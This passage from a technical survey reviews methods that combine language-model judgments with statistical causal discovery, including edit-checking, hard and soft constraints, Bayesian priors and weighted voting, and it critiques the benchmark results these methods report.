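| Cancer | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Child | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Insurance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Neuropathic pain | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Sachs | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
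| Sangiovese | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.79 |

These gains are hard to explain. The Insurance network has 52 arrows, and PC's scores imply that it proposed 65, of which 14 were right. After the edits, precision was 1.0 and recall 0.86, so GPT-4 must have removed or reversed all 51 wrong arrows and found about 30 missing ones without adding any false ones. Yet when a language model built the graph alone, only 7 percent of its arrows were right. Seeing PC's graph might help a model, but an improvement this large is surprising. The model may have memorised the benchmark graph, though that should also have helped when it worked alone.

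A second version of ALCM reports even higher F1 scores, between 0.84 and 0.98, but they are even less trustworthy. This version combines PC with two other algorithms and weights each by its accuracy against the true graph, which nobody has in a real application. On the neuropathic pain data, its reported F1 of 0.98 is also higher than both its precision (0.89) and its recall (0.977), which is impossible because F1 is an average of the two.

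### Keeping an edit only if the data support it

In *CauScientist*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the model propose edits but leave the decision to a statistical score. The procedure has four steps:

1. A discovery algorithm and a language model each produce a graph, and the one with the better BIC becomes the starting point.
2. The model sees the current graph and proposes one edit: adding, deleting or reversing an arrow.
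3. The program rejects the edit if it is invalid, for example because it creates a loop or deletes an arrow that isn't there. It also rejects a valid edit that does not improve the BIC.
4. Rejected edits go into a list, with the reasons, and the model sees this list before its next proposal. When the program accepts an edit, it clears the list.

The search ends after five statistical rejections in a row, or after as many rounds as there are variables.

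The BIC penalizes extra causes because they add parameters. A yes/no variable with three yes/no causes needs 8 parameters, one for each combination of the causes' values, and a fourth yes/no cause raises that to 16. With the 5,000 samples that Peng and colleagues used, the extra arrow must raise the log-likelihood by about 34 to improve the BIC.

The experiments tested two open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, on four networks. The starting graphs came from FCI or from AVICI, a neural network that predicts a causal graph directly from data. The table shows the structural Hamming distance (lower is better) with Qwen3-32B, averaged over five runs.

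| Network | Qwen3-32B alone | FCI | FCI with edits | AVICI | AVICI with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer (5 variables) | 0.0 | 16.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Asia (8 variables) | 1.4 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Alarm (37 variables) | 61.8 | 30.0 | 31.2 | 19.4 | 17.8 |

The largest gain, on Cancer with FCI, is measured against a strange baseline. FCI's scores there imply 20 arrows among five variables, one in each direction for every pair, but a DAG of that size can have at most ten. On the two small networks, the language model did well without any data, and combining it with FCI made the model's graph worse. The data check mattered more on Alarm, where Qwen3-32B alone made about 62 errors. But the edits there improved AVICI's graph only slightly and added one error to FCI's.

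The program rejected most proposals, accepting 21 percent of the edits from Qwen3-14B and 31 percent of those from Qwen3-32B. Of the 14B model's edits, 61 percent were invalid and about 18 percent were valid but did not improve the score. For the 32B model, those shares were 40 and about 29 percent. The smaller model's main problem was keeping track of the graph, and a stronger model would probably waste fewer proposals.

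### Which edits a data check can catch

A check against observational data can detect an edit only if the edit changes which independences the graph implies. In the smoking example (smoking → bronchitis → cough ← pollen, with cough → medicine), some edits change these independences and others don't.

| Wrong edit | What the edited graph implies | Can observational data expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Add smoking → cough | Smoking can affect cough even when bronchitis is fixed | Yes, the extra arrow does not improve the fit |
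| Delete pollen → cough | Pollen and cough are independent | Yes, they are dependent |
| Reverse cough → medicine | Medicine and bronchitis are independent | Yes, they are dependent |
| Reverse smoking → bronchitis | The same independences as before | No |

A language model could easily make the first edit by mistake, since smoking does cause coughing, though only through bronchitis in this graph. The data can correct that edit but not the last one, because the last one leaves the graph in the same equivalence class.

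CauScientist can test reversals of this kind only because its data include simulated experiments, in which Peng and colleagues set each variable from outside, one at a time. A graph with smoking → bronchitis reversed makes wrong predictions about these experiments and gets a worse score.

Most people who want to refine a graph have no such experiments. With only observational data, reversing smoking → bronchitis would in theory leave the BIC unchanged. CauScientist accepts an edit only if the score improves, so, barring small errors in estimating the score, it would reject the reversal whether it was right or wrong. A strict data check would block the edits for which outside knowledge is most useful. A method for observational data needs a different rule for those edits, such as Long and colleagues' tolerance.

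Even when an edit can be tested against the data, the test may give the wrong result. If a hidden variable drives both X and Y, a false arrow between them improves the score, so a language model's correct proposal to delete it will be rejected. In a small sample, the score's penalty for complexity can also outweigh a weak but real effect.

To show that BIC is a reliable guide, Peng and colleagues made five runs of 20 random edits, each starting from the true Alarm graph. Across the resulting 100 graphs, the correlation between BIC and the number of errors was 0.85. This is good evidence that very wrong graphs score badly, but weaker evidence that BIC is reliable for single edits to a nearly correct graph. This test, too, relied on data from experiments.

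### Drafting first and testing afterwards

*DMCD* (KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual order by having the language model draw the graph and using statistics to suggest the edits. GPT-5.2 receives the names, descriptions and units of the variables and drafts a DAG, leaving out variables it classifies as irrelevant. The program then tests every pair of variables in the draft for independence, correcting for the large number of tests. It flags pairs that look dependent although the graph implies independence, and pairs that the graph connects although the data show little dependence. GPT-5.2 then revises the graph in response to these mismatches.

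Unlike CauScientist's score, these tests are not binding. GPT-5.2 may keep an arrow that the data do not support if it judges the evidence against it to be weak. A variable that the draft leaves out cannot be added back, whatever the data show. Independence tests cannot distinguish equivalent graphs, so the directions of many arrows depend on the descriptions alone.

On every dataset that KaPatel and colleagues tried, DMCD had a higher F1 than earlier papers had reported for other algorithms. On six variables from weather stations, it scored 0.75, against 0.50 for PC. On seven versions of data from computer monitoring systems, it scored between 0.42 and 0.82, while the best competing algorithm scored between 0.27 and 0.45. Scores were much lower on a simulated chemical plant with 33 variables, where DMCD scored 0.21 and PC scored 0.18. NOTEARS, an algorithm that finds a graph by continuous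 optimisation, had a better structural Hamming distance on the plant than DMCD (35 against 44, where lower is better), although none of its arrows were correct.

It is unclear how much the tests contributed, because KaPatel and colleagues give scores only for the finished graphs, not for GPT-5.2's first drafts. The descriptions clearly mattered, because the F1 fell from 0.21 to 0.07 when the researchers replaced the plant's variable names and descriptions with neutral labels such as X1, even though the tests still had all the data.

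### How loops arise and how programs remove them

When a model classifies each pair separately, individually plausible answers can form a loop. The smoking graph contains bronchitis → cough → medicine. If the model's output adds an arrow from medicine to bronchitis, the three arrows form a loop. The new arrow may be right, since a patient may take medicine because of today's cough and have milder bronchitis tomorrow. But a DAG with a single node for each variable cannot contain a loop, so one arrow must be removed. A graph with separate nodes for today and tomorrow could keep them all.

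Long and colleagues' method avoids loops because it considers only graphs from the equivalence class, none of which has a loop. Methods that allow other edits need to check for loops. A program can do this by following the arrows from each variable. If it returns to a variable already on its path, it has found a loop.

The simplest remedy is to reject any arrow that would complete a loop, as CauScientist does with the model's proposals. The result then depends on the order of the edits. If medicine → bronchitis had been added before cough → medicine, the program would have rejected cough → medicine, which is correct. Batool and colleagues' method reduces this risk by adding the best-supported disputed edges first, ranked by a score that combines the data with the model's answers.

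Another remedy is to allow the loop and then delete its weakest edge. CauScientist does this to its starting graphs, deleting the edge with the lowest weight in each loop until no loops remain. In a later stage of their method, Batool and colleagues restore missing edges that the model strongly supports, then delete the lowest-scoring restored edge from any loop. This step never deletes edges from the earlier stage, so if one of those is false, it may delete a correct restored edge instead.

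Deleting an arrow to break a loop also removes the direct link between its two variables. In the loop A → B → C → A, deleting C → A implies that A and C are independent given B, which the data may contradict. Reversing the arrow to A → C also breaks the loop and keeps the link, but in a direction that neither the model nor the algorithm proposed.

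## How can a model's answers guide the algorithm while it searches?

An early mistake in a search can cause several others, and correcting one edge afterwards does not fix them. If the algorithm has the language model's answers while it searches, it can build the rest of the graph to fit them. Researchers have supplied the answers as rules that every graph must obey, as an extra term in the score, and as suggestions about which graphs to try first. A wrong answer does the most damage when it is treated as a rule and should do the least when it is only a suggestion.

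### Required and forbidden edges

A hard constraint excludes every graph that violates it, however well the graph fits the data. It can require or forbid the arrow X → Y. Weaker constraints require only a directed path from X to Y, or only that X come before Y in the causal order.

Ban, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *From Query Tools to Causal Architects*, used path constraints because GPT-4 was better at judging whether one variable affects another than whether the effect is direct. They asked GPT-4 to explain each variable, list the causal relations and check the list. Each statement GPT-4 kept became a constraint. The MINOBSx algorithm treated the constraints as hard, while CaMML treated them as soft, so strong enough data could outweigh them. The table shows the average structural Hamming distance (SHD, lower is better) for four of their eight networks, before and after adding GPT-4's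 statements.

| Network (samples) | Correct statements | MINOBSx, hard constraints | CaMML, soft constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (1,000) | 9 of 9 | 2.5 → 0.3 | 2.2 → 0.0 |
| Insurance (2,000) | 10 of 10 | 15.0 → 16.2 | 31.7 → 22.2 |
| Alarm (4,000) | 20 of 21 | 6.5 → 8.8 | 8.2 → 3.0 |
| Barley (8,000) | 17 of 24 | 33.7 → 54.5 | 81.2 → 82.3 |

On Barley, a network about growing malting barley, seven wrong statements came with about 21 extra errors under hard constraints. On Insurance, the graph got slightly worse even though every statement was correct. This can happen because the algorithm can satisfy a true path constraint with the wrong arrows.

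The two columns of the table differ in algorithm as well as in type of constraint, so the better results for soft constraints may not be due to the constraints alone. On Insurance and Barley, MINOBSx without any help made fewer errors than CaMML with GPT-4.

### Putting the statistics in the prompt

Takayama, Okuda and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Large Language Models in Causal Discovery*, let information flow both ways. Their method has four steps:

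1. Run a discovery algorithm without outside knowledge, then run it again on 1,000 resampled versions of the data. The share of these runs in which an arrow appears is its bootstrap probability.
2. For each ordered pair of variables, tell GPT-4 what the algorithm found and ask it to explain whether the result is plausible.
3. Show GPT-4 its own explanation and ask whether changing the first variable would affect the second, yes or no. Average the probability of "yes" over five attempts.
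4. Forbid the arrow if the average is below 0.05, require it if the average is at least 0.95, and run the algorithm again.

The question in step 3 covers any "direct or indirect impact", so a "no" is a good reason to forbid an arrow. A "yes" is a poor reason to require one, because the effect may pass through other variables in the graph.

The researchers varied how much of the statistical output GPT-4 saw. The table shows SHD on the Sachs data, which record 11 proteins in human cells. Exact Search finds the best-scoring graph without heuristics, and the only answers it can use from GPT-4 are those that forbid an arrow. DirectLiNGAM is a version of LiNGAM.

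| Algorithm | Without GPT-4 | GPT-4, no statistics | GPT-4, with the list of edges found | GPT-4, with bootstrap probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 24 | 15 | 25 | 23 |
| Exact Search | 31 | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| DirectLiNGAM | 29 | 17 | 15 | 22 |

GPT-4's constraints helped in almost every case, but adding the statistics to the prompt did not reliably improve the results further. With PC, adding them undid the benefit. When the prompt included PC's list of edges, the false positive rate of GPT-4's own answers rose from 0.11 to 0.53. The improvements are also less impressive than they look, because the error rates imply that the reference graph has 19 arrows, so a graph with no arrows would have an SHD of 19.

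Because GPT-4 may have memorised public benchmarks, Takayama and colleagues also used unpublished health-screening records. They picked a subset on which DirectLiNGAM made the obvious mistake of drawing an arrow from HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, to age. Adding GPT-4's constraints removed that arrow, and with two of the prompts the correct arrow from age to HbA1c appeared instead. This shows that the method can work on data GPT-4 has never seen, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose a case that needed fixing.

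GPT-4 was then given invented statistics to test how easily its answers would change. Whatever coefficient or bootstrap probability it was given, its probability of answering "yes" to whether blood sugar, weight or waist size affects age stayed below 0.00001. Its answers about true effects changed far more. It gave age → HbA1c a probability of 0.986 without statistics, but only 0.046 to 0.723, depending on the prompt, with the real statistics from the subset. At 0.046, the method forbids this arrow even though it is correct.

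A more basic problem with the design is that GPT-4 may agree with an arrow because the prompt says the algorithm found it. In that case, the constraint adds no new information, and the second run counts the same data twice. GPT-4's rejection of the arrows into age is more useful because it contradicted the statistics.

### Reviewing the graph and searching again

In Ban, Chen and colleagues' *Causal Structure Learning Supervised by Large Language Model* (2023), the model comments only on arrows that the algorithm has already drawn, and the algorithm then searches again:

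1. The algorithm learns a graph from the data.
2. For each arrow X → Y, GPT-4 chooses among four answers: changing X changes Y, changing Y changes X, changes in the two are not correlated, or uncertain.
3. If GPT-4 reverses the arrow, the program requires Y → X. If it answers "not correlated", the program forbids an arrow in either direction. The other two answers have no effect.
4. The algorithm searches again under all the constraints so far. The loop ends when a review adds no new ones.

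Ignoring GPT-4's yes answers is a sensible precaution. In a sample of pairs from eight networks, GPT-4 gave the right direction for about 92 percent of the true arrows, but it failed to identify 56 percent of the unconnected pairs as unconnected. Requiring an arrow for every yes would therefore add many false arrows to the graph.

The loop also requires far fewer questions than asking about every pair of variables. The 37 variables of Alarm form 666 pairs, while a learned graph has about 45 arrows. From their sampled error rates, Ban and colleagues estimate that reviewing a graph of N variables produces about 0.10N wrong constraints, while asking about every pair produces about 0.36 × N(N − 1)/2. For 37 variables, that is about 4 wrong constraints compared with 240.

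The next table compares the loop with the path constraints from the earlier paper, using hard constraints and MINOBSx for both. It shows the SHD divided by the number of true arrows.

| Network (samples) | Data alone | Path constraints before the search | Review loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (1,000) | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Alarm (1,000) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Barley (8,000) | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.38 |

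The loop improved the graph in 31 of 32 comparisons across eight networks, two sample sizes and two algorithms, and left it unchanged in the other. In small networks, where GPT-4 made few mistakes, asking everything in advance worked better than the loop. When the researchers compared hard and soft constraints inside the loop, this time with the same algorithms, hard constraints had the better average rank for every algorithm and score. So soft constraints are not always better, and the choice depends on how many of the model's answers are wrong.

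GPT-4 is asked only about pairs that the algorithm has linked, but the second search can still recover a missing arrow. In Ban and colleagues' example, the first graph has X₃ → X₂ when the true arrow is X₂ → X₃, and it also lacks X₁ → X₃. Once GPT-4 corrects the reversed arrow, X₂ alone cannot explain X₃, so the algorithm adds X₁ → X₃. Reversing the arrow in a finished graph, without searching again, would have left X₁ → X₃ out.

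The wording of the third answer is a weakness. If two variables are linked only by a common cause, as height and reading skill are, "not correlated" is false, so a model answering accurately has to choose "uncertain", and the false arrow stays in the graph.

### What one backward constraint does

Some wrong hard constraints do more harm than others. Chen, Ban and colleagues (2023) proved in *Mitigating Prior Errors in Causal Structure Learning* that with enough data, requiring an arrow between causally unconnected variables, or from an indirect cause to its effect, adds only that arrow. In the smoking graph (smoking → bronchitis → cough ← pollen, with cough → medicine), requiring smoking → cough would add a single error.

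One backward arrow can cause other errors in the graph. Suppose the model's answer is used to require cough → bronchitis, which reverses the true arrow. Among people who cough, bronchitis and pollen are dependent, and a graph containing cough → bronchitis can reproduce this only with a link between bronchitis and pollen. The arrow from smoking to bronchitis must also be reversed, because smoking → bronchitis ← cough would make smoking and cough independent, which they are not. The best-scoring graph that obeys the constraint therefore has at least two reversed arrows and one false link.

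The false link completes a triangle of bronchitis, cough and pollen. Chen and colleagues use such triangles as a warning sign. Their program finds the best graph under the constraints and flags every required arrow that belongs to a triangle. It then reverses the flagged arrows and searches again. If a reversed arrow is also in a triangle, the program drops the constraint and forbids any link between those two variables. In the example, it would replace cough → bronchitis with bronchitis → cough, and the triangle would disappear.

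In tests on four published networks and on random graphs, this method removed about 60 percent of the wrong constraints and kept about 90 percent of the correct ones. Some correct constraints are flagged as suspect because true graphs also contain triangles. The researchers drew the wrong constraints at random, whereas a language model's mistakes may follow a pattern, so these figures may not hold for constraints from a language model.

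The method cannot detect that a required arrow from bronchitis to smoking is wrong. With that arrow, the graph stays in the same equivalence class and needs no extra link to fit the data, so no triangle forms.

### Adding a belief to the score

A soft prior doesn't exclude any graph. It gives the model's opinion a weight, and Bayes' theorem says what the weight should be. Let G be a graph, D the data and λ the model's answers. Then

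P(G|D,λ) = P(D|G,λ) · P(G|λ) / P(D|λ)

Once we know the graph, the model's answers tell us nothing more about the data, so P(D|G,λ) is just P(D|G). The denominator is the same for every graph and can't affect the ranking. Taking logarithms gives

log P(G|D,λ) = log P(D|G) + log P(G|λ) + constant

The first term is the log marginal likelihood, which measures how well the graph predicts the data, averaged over the possible values of its parameters. BIC approximates it. The second term is the log prior. If the model believes in an edge with probability p, independently of the other edges, then a graph with the edge gets log p and a graph without it gets log(1 − p). Adding the edge therefore changes the total by

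change in BIC + log(p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.95 the last term, the log-odds, is log 19, or about 2.9. For p = 0.05 it is −2.9.

In a linear model with normally distributed noise, adding an edge with partial correlation r raises the log-likelihood by −(n/2) · log(1 − r²) and adds a penalty of ½ · log n. The table shows these values for a weak effect, r = 0.1.

| Samples | Gain in log-likelihood | BIC penalty | Change in BIC | Total if the model is 95% sure of the edge | Total if the model is 95% sure there is none |
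|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.3 | −1.8 | +1.1 | −4.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 3.5 | +1.6 | +4.5 | −1.4 |
| 10,000 | 50.3 | 4.6 | +45.6 | +48.6 | +42.7 |

With 100 samples, a confident answer from the model can add the edge when BIC alone would leave it out, and with 1,000 it can still keep the edge out when BIC alone would include it. If the model's answer gives a 95 percent probability that there is no edge, the data begin to outweigh it at about 1,300 samples. By 10,000, the model's answer hardly matters.

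Reversing smoking → bronchitis leaves the BIC unchanged at any sample size, so if the model gives one direction a probability of 95 percent, no amount of observational data will change that. An algorithm that returns only the best graph will use whichever direction the model rates as more probable, even if the split is 51 to 49. Reporting the probability with the arrow would be better, because readers could then tell a near coin toss from a confident answer.

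### How much confidence the model deserves

The table shows the model giving a real edge too low a probability, an error that data correct quickly. Confidence in an edge that does not exist takes longer to correct. Adding such an edge barely raises the log-likelihood, so only the BIC penalty of ½ · log n counts against it. The penalty exceeds the log-odds once n is greater than the square of the odds. At 95 percent confidence, the odds are 19 to 1, so about 360 samples are enough, ignoring chance variation. At 99.999 percent confidence, the odds are about 100,000 to 1, and the correction takes about ten billion samples.

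Ban and colleagues set CaMML's confidence to 0.99999 in their path-constraint experiments to maximise GPT-4's influence. That corresponds to log-odds of 11.5, but only 95 of GPT-4's 120 statements (79 percent) were correct, which would justify log-odds of about 1.3. CaMML uses a different score, and an arrow between variables with many categories adds more than one parameter, so fewer than ten billion samples would be needed to offset this confidence. Even so, the setting makes a soft constraint behave much like a hard one.

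The soft constraints still filtered out some errors. On Child, where 8 of 10 statements were right, CaMML mostly accepted the correct ones. On Insurance, where all the statements were right, it rejected about a quarter of them even at the highest confidence, probably because the sample was too small to show the effects. On Water, a network about waste-water treatment, the statements CaMML accepted were no more accurate than those it was given. Ban and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had mistaken correlations for causes. The data contain the same correlations, so they seem to support the incorrect statements.

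Wu and colleagues tested the filtering with GPT-4 on 14 networks of fewer than 100 variables. Some prompts contained carefully edited background knowledge, which often stated the causal relations outright. Others used general text from sources such as Wikipedia, with irrelevant and possibly incorrect material. GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers with the edited prompts, but the soft constraints rejected only a small share of the wrong answers with either kind. The improvement therefore came from the people who edited the prompts. Wu and colleagues suspect that the same is often true of published successes on small networks.

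Their result agrees with the arithmetic for false edges and for directions within an equivalence class, where the data provide little or no evidence against an error. It does not show that every soft prior fails, because the share of errors that remain in the graph depends on how much confidence the score assigns to them.

A method can also learn from the data how much to trust the prior, as *PRCD-MAP* (2026) does, instead of fixing that confidence in advance. With priors from a language model, its AUROC, the probability of ranking a true edge above a false one, rose by 0.067 on air-quality data and 0.089 on medical data. On traffic data, whose variables are anonymous numbers, the researchers had to build the prior from correlations. The gain there was only 0.002, so the uninformative prior did no harm. This approach works best for claims that the data can test. If the data cannot test an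 edge's direction, a method can at most judge the language model by its record on other edges.

### Can a score and a prior be added?

Wu and colleagues also argue that soft priors are mathematically unsound because the data score and the prior belong to different probability spaces and have different scales. Unlike the prior, BIC depends on the sample size, so one can overwhelm the other.

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability by the marginal likelihood, so their logarithms add. Adding the prior term to the data term is therefore correct if the prior term is the log of a real probability and the data term approximates the log marginal likelihood. The data term should outgrow the prior term, because evidence builds up as the sample grows, while an opinion formed before seeing the data stays the same size.

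Not every published score meets those conditions. A researcher who uses a doubled BIC must also double the log prior, and a score in bits needs a log prior in bits. Scores based on cross-validation do not approximate the marginal likelihood, so Wu and colleagues' objection still applies to them. BIC is only a rough approximation because it leaves out terms that do not grow with the sample. In a small sample, those terms can be as large as a log-odds of 2.9, so when the model's answer and the data conflict and are almost equally strong, the score may favor the wrong one.

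Wu and colleagues add that some scores already contain a prior, including BDeu, a common score for categorical data. BDeu's prior concerns the probabilities within a given graph, such as how often smokers get bronchitis. It doesn't conflict with a language model's prior, which concerns which graph is right.

Wu and colleagues also object that a prior destroys properties that search algorithms rely on. One is decomposability, which means that the score is a sum with one part for each variable and its parents, so an algorithm that changes the parents of cough needs to recalculate only cough's part. Path constraints do destroy this property, because whether smoking leads to medicine depends on every arrow in between. A prior on single edges keeps it, as in the method of Ban and colleagues, who write their prior as one term per variable, which the program adds to that variable's part of the score.

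The other property, local consistency, means that with enough data, adding an arrow raises the score if the two variables are still dependent given the current parents, and lowers it if they are not. Any fixed prior strictly between 0 and 1 preserves this in the limit, because both the likelihood gain from a real dependence and the BIC penalty eventually outgrow the prior's effect. With a prior of 0.99999, though, that may take ten billion samples, so Wu and colleagues' point is reasonable in practice.

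PC has no score to add a prior to, so some researchers instead subtract a number from the test statistic before comparing it with the usual threshold. Subtracting 3 is the same as raising the threshold by 3. For a test with one degree of freedom, that moves the threshold from 3.84 to 6.84 and the significance level from 0.05 to about 0.009. Wu and colleagues object that the reduced statistic no longer follows the distribution that the test assumes. But if the researcher chooses the number before seeing the data, this is an ordinary test with a stricter level for that pair of variables.

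### Hints that only steer the search

Wu and colleagues' rule is that a language model should never decide an edge. This excludes using its answers as hard constraints or as weights in the score. The model can still propose starting points, suggest changes and help with loops, as long as a statistical score or test determines the final graph.

They applied the rule to an evolutionary algorithm, which maintains a population of graphs, combines and alters them, and keeps those with the best scores. The language model rules out unlikely pairs at the start. During the search, it suggests which edges to add or remove, how to combine two graphs, and which edge to cut when a loop appears.

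Wu and colleagues tested the starting step and the evolutionary step separately on ten networks, with 1,000 samples and 30 runs each. For the starting step, independence tests did best on small networks, while the language models did better on medium and large ones. They limited the evolutionary step to 200, 400 or 600 score evaluations. GPT-4's suggestions led to the highest F1, but those from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 did about as well as ordinary random changes. All three models are far behind those of late 2026, so a current model might give better suggestions.

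The method does not fully follow the rule. If a pair is excluded at the start because of the model's answer and the search never reconsiders it, that answer alone determines that the graph has no edge there. Using the model's answers to choose which edge of a loop to cut can have the same effect.

Even an answer used only as a suggestion can determine an edge's direction. Suppose the search starts with no edge between smoking and bronchitis, and the model suggests trying smoking → bronchitis. The score improves, so the program keeps the arrow. Later it tries the reverse, which has exactly the same score, and a program that accepts only improvements rejects it. Both decisions were based on the score, but the direction came from the model. A random search would have left an arbitrary direction there, so the hint may well make the graph more accurate. It still breaks the rule, and the finished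 graph doesn't show that a hint was used.

Converting the final graph to its CPDAG removes the arrowheads that the data cannot support. The model's hints can then affect only how quickly the search finds a good equivalence class and whether it gets stuck before reaching the best one. However, the model no longer helps to orient the edges whose directions the data don't determine.

*Large Language Models are Effective Priors for Causal Graph Discovery* (Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) provides some evidence on how much hints change the result. The paper's algorithm builds graphs one edge at a time and explores by completing partial graphs at random, ordinarily with every permitted edge equally likely to come next. The researchers instead chose edges using a language model's probabilities, but still used the score to evaluate the graphs.

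To get the probabilities, they offered the model three answers for each pair: an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or no causal relation. They asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the models' answers were often inconsistent. An edge with probability P then gets a weight of exp(P/τ), where τ controls how closely the search follows the model. If one edge has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.2, the search picks the first about 55 times as often when τ is 0.1, but only 1.5 times as often when τ is 1. Intermediate values of τ usually worked best.

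The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they were poor at choosing which variables to link. Mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, was better at that, but it is symmetric and so cannot show the direction of a link. The researchers therefore also multiplied the values from the two sources. To see what each source contributed, they first built graphs from the priors alone, taking the edges with the highest values. The table shows the resulting SHD.

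| Network | Random | Llama 3 8B | Mutual information | Both multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 12.6 | 8.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Child | 45.3 | 43.1 | 25.7 | 28.0 |
| Insurance | 92.1 | 79.6 | 68.5 | 56.0 |

Llama 3's medical knowledge was too weak to help on Child, a network about newborn babies. On the other two networks, Llama 3 improved on mutual information by supplying the directions of edges.

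In the full search on Insurance, the benefit shrank as the researchers allowed more exploration. With the combined prior from another model, Mistral 7B, the SHD was 24 percent lower than with random choices on the smallest budget and 6 percent lower on a budget 100 times as large. This pattern would be expected if the prior only saves time, because a random search catches up when it runs longer.

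On Asia, by contrast, hints from Llama 2 7B alone lowered the SHD by 13 percent on the smallest budget and by 40 percent on the largest. In some of these runs, the graph was closer to the truth even though its score was worse. Hints that only saved time could not do that, so the model's answers must have affected which graph the search returned.

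## How do methods decide whether to believe the model or the data?

Most of the methods described so far fix in advance how much weight to give a language model's answers, but the right weight differs by subject. In Ban and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 made no mistakes about the Asia graph but several about the Barley graph. Someone refining a new graph can't tell which case applies, because checking the model's answers would require the true graph. Some newer methods estimate the model's reliability without the true graph, and others try to combine the model's answers with the data so that a bad estimate does little harm.

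### Learning from pairs with known answers

If the right answers are known for some similar pairs of variables, a program can learn from them when to trust the language model. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* does this for single cause-effect pairs. An algorithm infers the causal direction from measurements, and a language model infers it from a text description. A classifier learns to predict from the description's wording whether the language model is the one that's right. It trains only on pairs where the algorithm and the language model disagree, because the choice between them doesn't matter when they agree.

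The study used 102 of the Tübingen pairs, half for training and half for testing. On the test half, GPT-4o was right 75.1 percent of the time and an algorithm called bQCD 69.2 percent. Combining them, with a classifier that chose between their answers based on each pair's description, was right 79.5 percent of the time. Choosing at random, with a fixed probability, was right 73.9 percent of the time, so the classifier had learned something about which descriptions suited which source. But with about 50 test pairs, the gain over GPT-4o alone is two or three pairs. When bQCD was replaced with LiNGAM, which was right only 44 percent of the time, the combination did slightly worse than GPT-4o alone.

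The training set contained at most 36 disagreements, and even that many labelled pairs are rarely available for a new subject. The paper only outlines an extension to whole graphs, which would need to learn from a collection of graphs whose correct structure is already known.

### Using agreement as an answer key

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CauTion*, replace the known answers with pairs on which several algorithms agree. Their method has six steps:

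1. PC, GES and CaMML each produce a graph. For every pair of variables, each algorithm votes for an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, an undirected edge or no edge.
2. If all three vote for the same arrow, or all three vote for no edge, the program accepts that answer. All other pairs are disputed, including those that every algorithm links but leaves undirected.
3. The program picks 30 agreed pairs, treats the algorithms' answer as correct, and asks the language model about them. It estimates the model's accuracy separately for whether an edge exists and which way it points. It asks about direction in both orders and ignores contradictory answers.
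4. It estimates each algorithm's accuracy by comparing its votes with those of the other two, wherever those two agree.
5. It converts the accuracies into weights and takes a weighted vote on each disputed pair, first on existence and then on direction.
6. If the result contains a loop, the model sees the loop and may reverse or delete its uncertain edges. If that fails, the program deletes the edge in the loop with the least support from the algorithms.

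The model's accuracy at judging whether a link exists is weighted by the shares of disputed pairs that are linked and unlinked. Suppose an estimated 60 percent are truly linked, based on the votes, and the model correctly identifies 90 percent of the links but only half of the non-links. Its accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

If m is the model's accuracy and a is the algorithms' accuracy, the model's weight is

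w = (m − 0.5)³ / [(m − 0.5)³ + (a − 0.5)³]

Subtracting 0.5 gives no weight to a source no better than a coin toss. Cubing exaggerates the difference between the sources, as two made-up examples show.

| Question | Model's accuracy | Algorithms' accuracy | Weight without the cube | Model's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Existence | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

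With only three algorithms voting, the effect of the model's weight changes mainly at two thresholds. Above 0.5, the model's answer wins even if every algorithm votes the other way. Between 0.25 and 0.5, it can overturn a two-to-one vote if the algorithms are about equally accurate. Below 0.25, it can't, and the program saves money by not querying the model. In the invented case, the model would therefore decide every edge direction on which its two answers were consistent, but it would not affect which edges exist.

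The edge between smoking and bronchitis shows a weakness in the voting. PC and GES leave it undirected, but CaMML always returns a fully directed graph, so it has to choose a direction that the data can't justify. Undirected votes don't count towards direction, so CaMML's single vote is treated as unanimous. A language model with a weight of 0.84 overrules that vote, but the program keeps CaMML's direction if it rates the language model below the algorithms.

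### What CauTion achieved

The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five simulated datasets of 5,000 samples for each of six published networks. The table shows the average SHD (lower is better).

| Network (variables) | GES | Best other model-assisted method | CauTion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insurance (27) | 22 | 20 | 13 |
| Water (32) | 47 | 42 | 39 |
| Alarm (37) | 8 | 10 | 5 |
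| Barley (48) | 54 | 57 | 43 |
| Win95pts (76) | 40 | 69 | 28 |

On the three largest networks, GES, which uses no language model, made fewer errors than every model-assisted method except CauTion. Long and colleagues' method, which started from PC's graph, scored 72 on Win95pts, a network for diagnosing printer problems, the same as PC alone. So part of CauTion's lead over such methods comes from including GES as one of its voting algorithms. CauTion also used only about 26,000 tokens on Win95pts, compared with about 3 million for Takayama and colleagues' method.

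Graphs with fewer wrong edges sometimes predicted the effects of interventions less accurately. On Win95pts, CauTion's graph gave the wrong effect for about 343 ordered pairs of variables, compared with 179 to 230 for GES, depending on how its undirected edges are directed. GES had also found more of the true arrows, 84 percent compared with CauTion's 77 percent.

Peng and colleagues also ran the model-assisted methods with six language models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.2. CauTion had the lowest SHD on every network and varied little from model to model. A method that relies on the model alone made 100 errors on Barley with Qwen3-8B and 459 with DeepSeek-V3.2. CauTion is stable partly by design, because it gives almost no weight to a model that does badly on the 30 test questions, and the result is then close to a vote among the algorithms.

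### Are disputed pairs harder for the model too?

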